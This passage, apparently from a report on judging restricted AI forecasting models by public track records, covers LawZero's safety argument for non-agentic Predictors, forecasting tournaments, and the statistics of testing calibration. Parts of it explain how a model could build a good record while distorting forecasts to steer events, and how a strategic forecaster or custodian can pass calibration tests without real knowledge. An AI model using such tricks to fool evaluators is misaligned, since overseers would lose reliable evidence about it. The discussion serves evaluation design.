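They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each user. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence. Real errors would probably be related. A Predictor that generally underrates harm to vulnerable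 people could make thousands of these errors, so the true share could be vastly larger. They argue that C should stay small because consequence-invariant training does not directly reward being dangerous.

The paper specifies what the labelled data must look like but doesn't give a finished method for producing them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio, mentions critics who doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice and think it may arrive too late to matter.

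### What a record could test in LawZero's argument

A registry could test the accuracy argument as a whole. Suppose a Predictor registered 100 forecasts above 95% on unrelated questions, and only 70 of the events happened. At least one premise must have failed, but the record would not show which, because nobody could calculate the posterior and compare it with the forecasts. Training might have ended far from the posterior, or the posterior might have been overconfident. Dawid's theorem does not rule out an overconfident posterior, because it shows only that a Bayesian forecaster must expect to be well calibrated.

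Paired questions could test whether the Predictor separates facts from claims. One question could be whether variant 17 will keep half its activity in an independent test, and the other whether its maker will announce that it does. A model that merely imitates what people write might give similar answers to both, even where makers often exaggerate. Bengio and colleagues propose contrasting pairs like these to check their assumption about meaning.

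A record would provide little evidence about consequence-invariance, which Bengio and colleagues say is difficult to certify from behaviour alone. Sealing the forecasts makes this harder, because a forecast that nobody sees until the experiment is over cannot influence the result. A model that would distort its answers to steer events could therefore still build up an excellent record. A record also cannot test C and R, because they describe all the Predictors that training might produce, and a registry follows only one. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors across many training runs. Finding many at a similar level of error would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

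The custodian could also break LawZero's own rules by using the registry's scores to decide which version of the Predictor to keep. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing between versions by their accuracy after deployment, because this could favour versions that make self-fulfilling forecasts. Sealing the forecasts would greatly reduce this risk.

### A tournament with room for both views

The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament* will ask entrants to forecast the results of unfinished randomised trials in social science. Its organisers include research teams from Stanford, Toronto and Northwestern universities. Entrants will receive each trial's pre-analysis plan, in which the researchers state beforehand what they will measure and how. Entrants will then submit a probabilistic forecast for each outcome.

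The open division accepts any model, including one that nobody else can inspect, and is meant to show how well unrestricted models can do. Entrants in the reproducible division must supply a self-contained package that prepares the data, trains the model and regenerates the forecasts. To receive a prize there, they must also make their code and methods open source. Whoever controls a restricted model could therefore enter the open division without giving up that control, but could not win a prize in the reproducible division.

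The pilot has $500,000 in prizes across the two divisions, and the organisers have committed more than $1 million for later rounds. The tournament was due to open in December 2026, but there was no sign by 5 December that it had. Entrants would have three months to build their models before a deadline in March 2027. Scoring rounds would follow in May, August and November, and the winners would be announced in January 2028. The Agency Fund described all its dates as indicative.

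Anyone who is an author of a forthcoming trial, or could otherwise learn its results early, must disclose this at registration, and the organisers will assess each case. This rule depends on honesty, since an entrant with a friend on a trial team could keep quiet. The organisers will also drop any trial whose results come out before the submission deadline. Both divisions will use the same scoring rule, which accounts for accuracy and how well entrants judge their own uncertainty. The organisers haven't yet published the formula, so it isn't clear whether the rule is proper.

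Reproducible entries compete in both divisions, so the best open score cannot be worse than the best reproducible one. If a reproducible entry wins both, secrecy brought no advantage in this contest. If a closed model wins the open division, its lead will give a rough idea of what users lose by insisting on reproducibility, although part of any winner's lead is luck. The scores will not show which forecasts deserve more trust outside the contest, but others will be able to test the winning reproducible programs on trials they choose.

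Two other contests have terms that fall between these divisions. The forecasting platform Metaculus required bot makers in its spring 2026 tournament to share their code or a description of how the bot worked, and to let a staff member inspect the code. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed to entries on 30 November, entrants submitted programs that predict whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The organisers ran these on unreleased data, and the top ten teams must publish their code. Private inspection is probably more realistic for a custodian worried about misuse, since one trusted body could confirm which program made the forecasts without anyone else receiving it.

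Supporters and critics of relying on a record disagree about the answers to six factual questions:

- Can a forecaster who knows nothing about a subject pass the tests that a registry would use?
- How many settled questions does it take to tell a reliable model from an overconfident or lucky one?
- Can a registry prove when a custodian made a forecast and which model produced it?
- How much can a custodian improve its record without improving the model?
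- Which sciences produce results quickly enough to judge a model while people are still using it?
- Does good calibration on questions with quick answers carry over to slower or more consequential ones?

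## Whether a forecaster who knows nothing can pass

A strategic forecaster knows nothing about the subject and chooses its forecasts only to pass the test. If such a forecaster can build a good record, then a good record does not prove that a model knows anything. Given enough questions, a strategic forecaster can always pass a test of calibration alone, and it can pass many stricter tests too. Beating a good benchmark by a clear margin is much harder for it.

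### Answering the base rate and pairing the questions

The simplest trick is to answer the base rate every time. The forecaster in the enzyme example did this, saying 40% to all twenty questions, and was perfectly calibrated. On a short record, such a forecaster can even look better calibrated than a perfect expert. Suppose 100 questions have true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, with ten questions at each level, and an expert states every probability correctly. With only ten outcomes in each group, the observed frequencies differ from the forecasts by luck, and the expert's expected calibration error is about 0.017. A forecaster who always says 50% has all 100 outcomes in one group, where luck matters less, and an expected error of about 0.002. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), every earlier calibration measure gave forecasters a reason to misreport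 when the test used a random sample. The paper introduces one that does not. The Brier score, where lower is better, already ranks the expert ahead, at about 0.17 against 0.25 for the forecaster who always says 50%.

Another trick does not even require knowing the base rate. The custodian registers two questions, "Will variant 17 keep at least half its activity?" and "Will variant 17 lose more than half its activity?", and gives each 50%. Exactly one answer must be yes, so a thousand such pairs guarantee perfect calibration at 50%. The same trick works at other levels. If the custodian divides all possible results into five ranges and gives each 20%, exactly one forecast in five comes true.

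An independent question setter can block this by asking about each experiment only once. The setter also needs a fixed convention, such as "yes" always meaning that the variant passed. If the setter tossed a coin to decide whether to ask about passing or failing, about half the answers would be "yes", and a forecaster who always said 50% would look calibrated again. Under the fixed convention, if only 10% of variants pass, that forecaster has a calibration error of 0.16. But the setter cannot block the base-rate trick, because anyone can learn the base rate from earlier results.

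### Staying calibrated by tossing coins

It is hard for a registry to catch these tricks by testing calibration more closely. Dawid and Vovk's test, for example, compares the number of events that happened with the number the forecasts implied, and counts a z beyond about 2 against the forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, describe a rule that keeps these two numbers close together. The forecaster starts at 50%, then says 100% whenever its forecasts have been too low on average and 0% whenever they have been too high. The two numbers then always differ by half an event, and z is 1 or −1 whatever happens.

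Checking each stated probability separately exposes this rule, because some of the events it put at 100% will not happen. No fixed rule can pass this check if the outcomes are the worst possible ones for it. If the event happened every time the forecast was below 50%, and never otherwise, all the forecasts below 50% would be too low and the rest would be too high.

In 1998, Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can escape by randomising. Pomatto, in *Calibration and Approachability*, a set of lecture slides, gives a version with only two forecasts, 25% and 75%. The forecaster counts as calibrated if, in the long run, events it puts at 75% happen at least half the time and events it puts at 25% happen at most half the time. It tracks two running errors:

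- The deficit, d = (½ − h₇₅) × s₇₅, where h₇₅ is how often the 75% events have happened and s₇₅ is the share of all forecasts that were 75%.
- The excess, e = (h₂₅ − ½) × s₂₅, defined in the same way for the 25% forecasts.

It is easier to work with totals. Let D and E be d and e multiplied by the number of rounds so far. A 75% forecast adds ½ to D if the event does not happen and subtracts ½ if it does. A 25% forecast adds ½ to E if the event happens and subtracts ½ if it does not. The rule for the next forecast is:

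1. If D is zero or negative, forecast 75%.
2. Otherwise, if E is zero or negative, forecast 25%.
3. If both are positive, forecast 25% with probability D/(D + E) and 75% with probability E/(D + E).

The forecaster therefore tends to avoid whichever forecast has the worse record. Six rounds might go like this:

| Round | D and E before | Chance of saying 25% | Forecast | Event happens? | D and E after |
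|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 75% | no | ½, 0 |
| 2 | ½, 0 | 1 | 25% | yes | ½, ½ |
| 3 | ½, ½ | 1/2 | 75% | no | 1, ½ |
| 4 | 1, ½ | 2/3 | 25% | no | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 25% | yes | 1, ½ |
| 6 | 1, ½ | 2/3 | 75% | yes | ½, ½ |

The record still looks poor, because only one of the three 75% events happened, while two of the three 25% events did. But the errors per round, d and e, are down to 1/12 each and keep shrinking.

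To see why, we can track D² + E², counting a negative total as zero. When both totals are positive and the event is going to happen, a forecast of 25% increases E² by E + ¼, and a forecast of 75% changes D² by −D + ¼. Weighted by the probabilities in the rule, the E and the −D cancel, leaving an average growth of ¼. They also cancel if the event is not going to happen, and the other cases add no more than ¼ either. So after T rounds D² + E² averages at most T/4, and the typical size of the errors per round is at most 1/(2√T), which is 0.05 after 100 rounds and 0.005 after 10,000. The argument assumes only that the outcomes do not depend on the forecaster's current coin toss, a condition an enzyme easily meets.

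Foster and Vohra's theorem holds however finely the forecasts are divided, so a strategic forecaster can pass a calibration test whether the bands are ten points wide or one. But the rule's forecasts don't help the user make decisions. If every variant has a 50% chance, the forecasts of 25% and 75% have an expected Brier score of 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% every time.

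Outsiders might catch the forecaster by testing subsets, as Dawid suggested. Foster and Vohra (2011) give an example in *Calibration*, a survey of this research. Results repeat in the order fail, fail, pass, pass, and the forecaster always says 50%. It is calibrated overall, on the odd-numbered questions and on the even-numbered ones. But the result after two failures in a row is always a pass, so a judge who looks only at those questions will catch it. The survey also describes a scheme that starts with no knowledge and eventually becomes calibrated on every subset that a computer program could pick out from past results. This is consistent with Dawid's theorem that two forecasters who pass on enough subsets must come to agree, because a forecaster can learn from the outcomes as they arrive. However, the scheme may not reach that level of calibration until long after the registry has closed.

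### Why stricter tests of the same kind fail

A forecaster using the Foster–Vohra rule must know the result of each question before answering the next. A custodian that seals 200 forecasts on one day gets no such feedback, so it cannot use the rule. But Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved a more general theorem, which covers forecasts announced in full at the start.

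Let ω be the list of results and P a forecast that gives a probability to every possible list. A test T looks at both and returns "pass" or "reject". Suppose it always decides after a finite number of results and passes a true expert, one who knows and reports the real probabilities, at least 1 − ε of the time:

P{ω : T(ω, P) = pass} ≥ 1 − ε for every P.

Then for any δ above zero, however small, there is a lottery ζ over forecasts such that

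ζ{P : T(ω, P) = pass} ≥ 1 − ε − δ for every ω.

If the test passes 95% of true experts, a strategic forecaster can pass with a probability arbitrarily close to 95%. The only randomness is in how the forecaster chooses its forecasts, so the guarantee holds whatever the results turn out to be.

In a test with a single yes-or-no question, an expert who knows that the chance of a "yes" is exactly 50% will forecast 50%. The test cannot reject that forecast after a "yes" without rejecting this expert half the time, and the same is true after a "no". So anyone can pass by saying 50%.

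A longer test can be treated as a game between the forecaster and an opponent who chooses the probabilities behind the results and wants the forecaster to fail. If the opponent had to announce its choice first, the forecaster could copy it and pass, just as a true expert would. Announcing a lottery over several sets of probabilities wouldn't help the opponent, because the lottery amounts to one more set, which the forecaster could also copy. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that the forecaster does almost as well when it has to choose first, as long as it can randomise.

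Keeping the test secret does not stop a forecaster who knows nothing from passing if every test the judge might use passes true experts. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecaster can treat the secret test as a random draw from the possible tests, which is itself a test that passes true experts.

More data does not help either. Olszewski and Sandroni considered tests that can run forever but can reject a forecaster only on the basis of the forecasts and results so far. They proved that if such a test rarely rejects a true expert, a strategic forecaster can pass it. Shmaya extended this to practically any mathematically definable test of forecasts issued one at a time. These results are a problem for Dawid's prequential principle, under which a judge may look only at the forecasts and the outcomes. A judge who follows it cannot both pass every expert and be sure of stopping a strategic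 forecaster.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) showed in *A nonmanipulable test* that tests can manage both, but such tests are impractical. In a version from Pomatto, the forecaster announces probabilities for an endless series of experiments, each of which succeeds or fails. The judge finds a number n so large that, according to this forecast, there is less than a 5% chance that the first n experiments all succeed and a later one fails. The judge rejects the forecast only if that happens, so a true expert is rejected less than 5% of the time. A strategic forecaster who draws from a finite list of forecasts has no such protection, because a long enough run of successes followed by one failure would get every forecast on the list rejected. If one of the first n experiments fails, the forecaster passes at once, but n might be in the billions, and if the experiments keep succeeding, the judge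 never reaches a verdict.

### Beating a benchmark by a hair or by a margin

A more practical idea is to compare the model with a benchmark forecaster using a likelihood ratio. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to what actually happened, divided by the same product for the benchmark. The ratio is above 1 if the model gave the results as a whole a higher probability than the benchmark did. Its logarithm is the model's lead in total log score.

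*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) shows that requiring a ratio above 1 is not enough. With n yes-or-no questions, there are 2ⁿ possible lists of results. The strategic forecaster picks one at random, gives it zero probability, and raises the benchmark's probabilities for all the others slightly, by the same factor. Its ratio is then above 1 on every list except the one it picked. Whatever the results, it passes with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, which is 99.9% for ten questions.

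When the forecaster takes the questions one at a time, the trick works like a gambler doubling the stake after every loss. Suppose the benchmark gives "yes" a 50% chance on each of three questions, and the forecaster gives the sequence yes-yes-yes zero probability. On the first question, the forecaster gives "yes" a 43% chance. If the answer is "no", it is ahead of the benchmark by a ratio of 8/7 and copies the benchmark from then on. If the answer is "yes", it lowers the chance to 33% on the second question, and if that answer is also "yes", to 0% on the third. A "no" at any point puts it ahead by the same 8/7, so it loses only if all three answers are "yes".

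A cruder trick can do nearly as well in a sealed batch where each question gets its own probability. If the benchmark gives every candidate a 10% chance, the forecaster says 9% for one candidate and copies the benchmark on the rest. If the benchmark is right, that one candidate has a 90% chance of failing, and when it fails the forecaster beats the benchmark by a ratio of 0.91/0.90, or about 1.01.

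The remedy is to demand a margin. Let Q be the benchmark's forecast for the whole list, and suppose for the moment that Q is right. The average likelihood ratio of any other forecast P is then

Σ Q(ω) × P(ω)/Q(ω) = Σ P(ω) = 1.

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 cannot reach 20 more than one time in 20, or those cases alone would push the average above 1. So if the registry requires a ratio of at least 20, a strategic forecaster passes at most 5% of the time when the benchmark is right. Randomising does not help, because the limit applies to every forecast the forecaster might draw. To reach 20 by striking out lists, the forecaster would have to strike out 95% of the benchmark's probability, and would then fail 95% of the time. Updated after each result, the ratio is an e-value, a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever one checks it.

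The margin also excludes some real experts. Suppose the benchmark always says 50%, and an expert correctly assigns 55% to half of 100 independent questions and 45% to the rest. The expert would need at least 68 results on the likelier side to reach a ratio of 20, but can expect only 55, and will pass less than 1% of the time. The model in the earlier example of twenty enzyme forecasts would also fail, because its forecasts gave the results only about twice the probability that the constant 40% did.

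This is why Sandroni's theorem, which covers only tests that pass every true expert, does not apply to the margin. Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009) argues that a test loses little by giving up this requirement. Stewart's test compares the expert's forecasts with the tester's own, which the tester updates as results come in. A true expert fails only if the tester's forecasts quickly approach the true probabilities without help, in which case the tester hardly needs the expert. To pass, the expert's forecasts must beat the tester's and also keep differing from them. Otherwise a strategic forecaster could get ahead once and then copy the tester.

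The 5% limit depends on the benchmark being right. If the benchmark assigns 50% to each of ten questions where the true chance of success is 10%, and all ten fail, a forecaster who knows only the base rate gets a ratio of 357. A large margin over a weak benchmark therefore shows only that the forecaster had information missing from the benchmark.

### Other ways to catch a strategic forecaster

Researchers have proposed several other ways to stop a forecaster who knows nothing from passing. Pomatto studies what happens when the tester can rule out some kinds of forecast in advance. Suppose the tester knows that 100 variants all have the same chance of passing a heat test, independently of each other, but doesn't know what that chance is. The tester compares the forecaster with an imaginary observer who starts by treating every chance from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. If 40 variants pass,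 a forecaster who announced 40% gave those results about eight times the probability that the observer did, while one who announced 60% gave them about 1/400 of the observer's probability. A forecaster who picked a percentage at random would beat the observer about one time in five in this case, and less often with more variants.

Pomatto proves that this works whenever the uncertain observer's forecasts end up far from every forecast the tester allows. He also proves that, for a given amount of data and a given chance of passing true experts, some test based on likelihood ratios minimizes the chance of passing that a strategic forecaster can guarantee. But if the tester's assumption is wrong, the test may reject an expert whose forecasts are correct.

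A registry that accepts only a separate probability for each question, sealed in advance, imposes a restriction of this kind because it treats the questions as independent. This weakens the striking-out trick when the benchmark assigns 50% to every question. For any list of results and its exact opposite, the forecaster's two likelihood ratios against the benchmark multiply to no more than 1, so the forecaster can beat the benchmark on at most one of the two lists. It can therefore win on at most half of all possible lists, whereas it can win on all but one if it is allowed to spread probability over whole lists.

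Another option is to compare rival forecasters. *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a test called cross-calibration, which checks, for example, how often events happened when one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%. The frequency cannot be both 40% and 30%, so if the two keep disagreeing like this, at least one must fail. The paper proves that a true expert always passes in the long run. A strategic forecaster tested alongside a true expert fails except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. Even without a true expert, a stricter version of the test almost always fails all but one of the strategic forecasters, though it may also reject some true experts.

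These results hold only if the forecasters act separately. Forecasters who coordinate their random choices can pass together, and one who knows a rival's strategy in advance can tailor its own to pass. Two companies with gated predictors could avoid both problems by sealing their forecasts on the same questions before opening either set, provided they did not collude.

*The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) examines how much computing a strategic forecaster needs. It describes a quick test that treats the results as encoding a large number followed by its factors. The test fails any forecaster who did not give a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. To be sure of passing without knowing the future, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, which most computer scientists believe no ordinary computer can do efficiently. This shows that some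 of the strategies in Sandroni's theorem need too much computing to use in practice. The finding has little bearing on a registry of enzyme tests, because the results of those tests do not encode factoring problems and the coin-tossing rule for calibration needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, conclude that judges should test expertise by the Brier score instead of calibration alone. Their argument uses a procedure they call "calibeating", in which someone else replaces each probability a model states with how often the event happened when the model stated that probability before, much as the user in the enzyme example read 80% as 60%. They prove that, in the long run and whatever the outcomes, the new forecasts improve on the model's Brier score by at least the model's calibration error. Anyone who sees the forecasts in time can do this without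 knowing any chemistry, so good calibration is weak evidence of expertise.

The choice of score still matters. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that good calibration under the Brier score carries over to every other proper score with a finite range, which excludes the log score. Calibeating does not carry over in the same way. They construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score. A custodian who could choose the score afterwards might therefore pick one on which the losing forecaster wins.

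### What the theorems mean for a custodian with a real model

The general impossibility results are probably a smaller threat to a registry than they first appear. They describe what a strategic forecaster could guarantee against the worst possible results, but the results of real experiments aren't chosen to make a forecaster fail. Sandroni proved that a winning lottery exists for each test, but finding it could be very hard when the test is complicated. A judge also doesn't need a test that every conceivable expert would pass.

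The specific tricks are a threat because anyone can answer with the base rate, toss weighted coins or shade one forecast from 10% to 9%. A registry that certified models for calibration alone, or for any lead over the benchmark, could certify a model that knows nothing.

Calibration is still useful when the forecaster knows nothing, because it protects users who act on the forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that a user who always takes the best action for a calibrated forecaster's stated probability could not have done noticeably better, in the long run, by consistently reading the forecasts differently, such as by treating every 80% as 60%. For example, a laboratory that relies on a constant 40% will still budget correctly for the number of failures.

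A margin of 20 also leaves a strategic forecaster some chance of passing, and whether a custodian would try depends on the stakes. With a 5% chance of success, the custodian benefits on average from trying if the gain from passing is more than 19 times the loss from failing. A custodian that could choose which predictions to show would lose almost nothing by failing and could try again.

A company with a real model could run a good public model on the same questions and register those answers as its own, which is more tempting than any of these tricks. The forecasts would be useful, and might easily clear the margin against a benchmark that uses only the base rate, but they would provide no evidence about the restricted model. The registry can guard against this by using the best public model as the benchmark, with its forecasts fixed on the same day from the same background information.

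## How many settled predictions a verdict needs

The number of settled questions a tester needs depends mainly on how small an error they want to detect. Fewer than a hundred forecasts can be enough to show that events given a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time, but it takes about ten thousand to show that a stated 0.1% should have been 0.2%. These figures assume that the questions are unrelated and that the tester checks the results only once, after a preset number of forecasts. A real registry may well meet neither condition, in which case the tester needs more forecasts or stricter tests.

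### One probability level at a time

Suppose a model gives each of N enzyme variants a 90% chance of passing a heat test, and a tester wants to know whether the true pass rate might be only 80%. Even if the model is right, the observed rate will differ from 90% by luck. The usual measure of this variation is the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true rate.

The tester has to limit two kinds of mistake. One is rejecting a sound model. If the tester rejects only when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from 90%, in either direction, this happens about 5% of the time. The other is missing a real error. If the true rate is 80%, the observed rate has an 80% chance of falling below a line 0.84 standard deviations above 80%. The ten-point gap has to be wide enough for both distances. That condition gives the formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page from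 the US standards institute's handbook that explains how to check a factory's share of defective items:

N ≥ [(1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the stated probability and p₁ the true one. If the stated probability is 90% and the true one is 80%, the expression in square brackets is (1.96 × 0.3 + 0.84 × 0.4)/0.1, or about 9.25. Squaring it and rounding up gives 86 forecasts. With that many, the tester rejects the model as overconfident if 71 or fewer variants pass.

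| Model says | True frequency | Forecasts needed | Events expected if the model is right | Events expected at the true frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86 | 77 | 69 |
| 90% | 85% | 316 | 284 | 269 |
| 1% | 2% | about 980 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 9,900 | 10 | 20 |

Halving the gap from ten points to five nearly quadruples the number of predictions needed. For rare events, the last two rows show that the tester needs enough forecasts to expect about 10 events if the model is right and 20 if events are twice as common as it predicts, which takes longer the rarer the event is. The formula is an approximation. NIST's correction adds 1 divided by the gap, written as a decimal, which raises 86 to 96 and 9,900 to about 10,900.

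A short record of forecasts often fails to reveal that a model is overconfident. Suppose a model makes 20 forecasts, each giving a variant a 90% chance of passing. A tester who allows a false-alarm rate of at most 5% can reject the model only if 15 or fewer variants pass. If the true pass rate is 80%, this happens 37% of the time. OpenAI's Bio-Probe has 21 questions, so it could not reliably detect an error of this size.

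A model that is not rejected may still be wrong. If 77 of 86 variants pass, almost exactly as forecast, the result is compatible with true pass rates from about 81% to 94%. A registry should therefore publish that range along with the verdict.

### When nothing happens

Forecasts of very small probabilities often produce a record with no events. The highest event rate r that would still produce no events in n trials at least 5% of the time solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* explains for side effects in small medical trials. For more than about 30 trials, r is close to 3/n, which drug-safety specialists call the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's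 trials.

Suppose a model gives each of 300 candidate molecules a 0.1% chance of being toxic, and none is. The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the true rate at 1%, ten times the model's estimate. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 molecules with none toxic. But if the model's estimate were exactly right, an average of three in 3,000 would be toxic, and there would be none only 5% of the time. A registry with a few hundred settled questions therefore cannot distinguish 1% from 0.1%, even though the log score depends heavily on the difference.

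### Pooling all the probability levels

Few registries will have 86 forecasts at exactly 90%. The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that uses forecasts at every level without sorting them into groups. It compares the Brier score with the score that the forecasts themselves imply. A forecaster who says p and is right expects a squared gap of p(1 − p). If the outcome is x, the actual squared gap exceeds this by

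(x − p)² − p(1 − p) = (x − p)(1 − 2p).

The test adds up these differences and divides by the typical size of the total when the forecasts are right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the result as

z = Σ(x − p)(1 − 2p) / √Σ(1 − 2p)²p(1 − p).

As with Dawid and Vovk's test, a z above about 2 or below about -2 counts against the forecaster. In the earlier example, six of the ten events forecast at 80% happened, as did two of the ten forecast at 20%. The Brier score was 0.22, while the forecasts implied a score of 0.16. Over twenty questions, the difference adds up to 1.2. For a calibrated forecaster, the standard deviation of that total is 1.07, so z is 1.1, which could easily be luck.

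The two tests detect different faults. If four of the ten events at 20% had happened instead of two, the model would have been overconfident at both levels, but ten events would have happened in total, the number the forecasts implied. Dawid and Vovk's z would be 0, while Spiegelhalter's would be 2.2. If none of the events at 20% had happened, the forecasts would have been too high at both levels. Dawid and Vovk's z would then be −2.2, and Spiegelhalter's would be 0. A registry could run both tests, as long as it announced this beforehand and made each test stricter to keep the overall rate of false alarms at 5%.

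Pooling forecasts made at different probabilities greatly shortens the wait for a verdict. If a model assigns 90% to events that happen 80% of the time and 10% to events that happen 20% of the time, then 43 forecasts of each kind are as informative under Spiegelhalter's test as 86 of one kind.

*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) points out that the factor (1 − 2p) gives most weight to confident forecasts and no weight to a forecast of 50%. The 2025 review also cites experiments in which researchers deliberately spoiled a calibrated model. Spiegelhalter's test gave weaker evidence of the damage than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares forecast and actual counts group by group. No test is best at detecting every fault, so researchers have to choose one before they see the results.

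### Why calibration error is never zero

Many readers will look at the calibration error in Murphy's formula instead of a test. Luck inflates this number on a short record, as it did for the perfect expert with 100 questions. If a group contains n forecasts of p and all of them are right, the squared gap between p and the observed frequency still averages p(1 − p)/n. Weighting each group by its share of the N forecasts and adding them up gives an expected calibration error of

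Σp(1 − p)/N,

with one term in the sum for each group. For the expert's ten groups, from 5% to 95%, the sum is 1.675. A perfect forecaster with 350 settled questions should therefore expect a calibration error of about 0.005, however the forecasts are spread over the ten groups.

A model whose forecasts are all five percentage points too high has a true calibration error of only 0.0025, half of what luck adds to the measured error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this overstatement grows as the model's true error shrinks, so it is largest for the best-calibrated models. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) warns that the overstatement may also differ between models, which can make comparisons misleading.

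That paper's remedy is to estimate luck's contribution and subtract it. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction to the forecasts from one part of the record and measures how much it improves the score on the rest. A poor correction can only lower this estimate of calibration error, so the method tends to underestimate the error, while the usual method tends to overestimate it. A registry operator could also simulate thousands of records in which every stated probability is right, then publish how often the simulated error is as large as the real one.

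### Detecting a lead over a benchmark

The model must also beat a benchmark forecaster. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) calculated how many questions that takes in *Foresight Arena*. Foresight Arena is a contest in which AI agents submit sealed forecasts on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the benchmark is the market price.

Let b be the benchmark's probability, p the model's and q the true one. The model's lead on a question is the benchmark's squared gap minus its own:

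(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2x(b − p).

Only the outcome x is random, so the variance of the lead, which is its standard deviation squared, is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². To have an 80% chance of detecting an average lead of a, with a 5% risk of crediting a model that has none, the tester needs

n ≥ (2.49/a)² × 4q(1 − q)(b − p)².

The paper sets q at 50% and the gap between model and market at 15 points. Detecting a lead of 0.02 then takes 348 predictions, a lead of 0.01 takes 1,392, and a lead of 0.005 takes 5,567.

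The fixed 15-point gap is a strong assumption. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, its expected lead is the square of its gap from the market, so a lead of 0.01 implies a gap of ten points. With that gap, the formula gives about 620 predictions instead of 1,392. A badly calibrated model needs many more. Overconfidence, for example, lowers the model's score and also makes its real knowledge much harder to detect. In the twenty enzyme forecasts, the model's lead over the constant 40% was also 0.02, but its forecasts were 20 or 40 points away from that benchmark. If the observed frequencies were the true ones, detecting the lead would take about 1,400 such forecasts. If a user corrected the 80% forecasts to 60%, the lead would double to 0.04, and about 125 would be enough.

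When a model copies the benchmark on a question, its lead there is exactly zero, and the question provides no evidence about the model. If it copied the benchmark on 300 of 350 questions, the verdict would depend on the other 50. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest scoring only the questions on which the two clearly disagree. Their formula implies that the random error grows with the size of the disagreement, although they say it shrinks. The proposal can still work because, when the model is right, the expected lead grows with the square of the disagreement, while the random error grows only in proportion to it. The registry would have to fix the cut-off for a clear disagreement before seeing any outcomes.

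The paper's leaderboard lists real language models, but all its scores come from a simulation, so they are not evidence about those models. The simulation does show how little we can conclude from 350 predictions. The best simulated agent led the market by 0.0049, with a standard error of 0.0036, a lead that luck could easily produce. The paper also reports that one agent was better calibrated than the market, with an error of 0.0051 against the market's 0.0079 when predictions were split into ten groups. A perfect forecaster would average about 0.005, and luck typically moves that figure by about 0.002, so the difference is weak evidence of better calibration.

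### What related questions cost

All the numbers so far assume that one outcome carries no information about another once the forecasts are known. Experiments often violate this assumption. If a laboratory tests ten enzyme variants in the same heating block and the block runs too hot, all ten may fail.

Suppose that questions come in groups of m, and any two outcomes in a group have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. The variance of the group's total is then larger than for unrelated questions by a factor of

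1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the 316 forecasts needed to distinguish 90% from 85% become about 885. An actual set of 316 forecasts related in this way would carry as much information as 113 independent ones, which is its effective sample size.

A tester who ignores the correlation will reject too many sound models. With a factor of 2.8, a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time raises them about 24% of the time.

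Adding questions to the same group soon stops helping. If 200 variants from one laboratory have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, their effective sample size is 4.9, and no number of extra variants could bring it above 5. If the 200 variants came from twenty laboratories, ten from each, the effective sample size would be 71.

Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but a tester can avoid assuming one by treating each group as a single observation and measuring how much the groups' average errors vary. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend such methods for markets on the same election. Banks face the same problem when they check forecasts of loan defaults, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* notes that Spiegelhalter's test assumes independent defaults, and describes an alternative that uses each year's overall default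 rate and so allows borrowers to be related within a year. But the sample size then becomes the number of years instead of the number of borrowers, and the test has only moderate power. A registry that gets all its questions from three laboratories would have the same difficulty.

### Testing as results arrive

People may be tempted to check a public record after every result. The custodian may then announce success, or a critic failure, when the record happens to favor that verdict. Standard tests do not allow for these repeated checks, each of which raises the probability of crossing the threshold for a verdict by chance.

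Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two forecasters with equally good expected Brier scores to measure the effect. A standard test at the 5% level should wrongly favour one particular forecaster 5% of the time. When the tester also checked the results after 150, 300 and 450 of the 600 forecasts, and stopped at the first significant difference, the rate rose to 12%. It reached 15% in some of their simulations.

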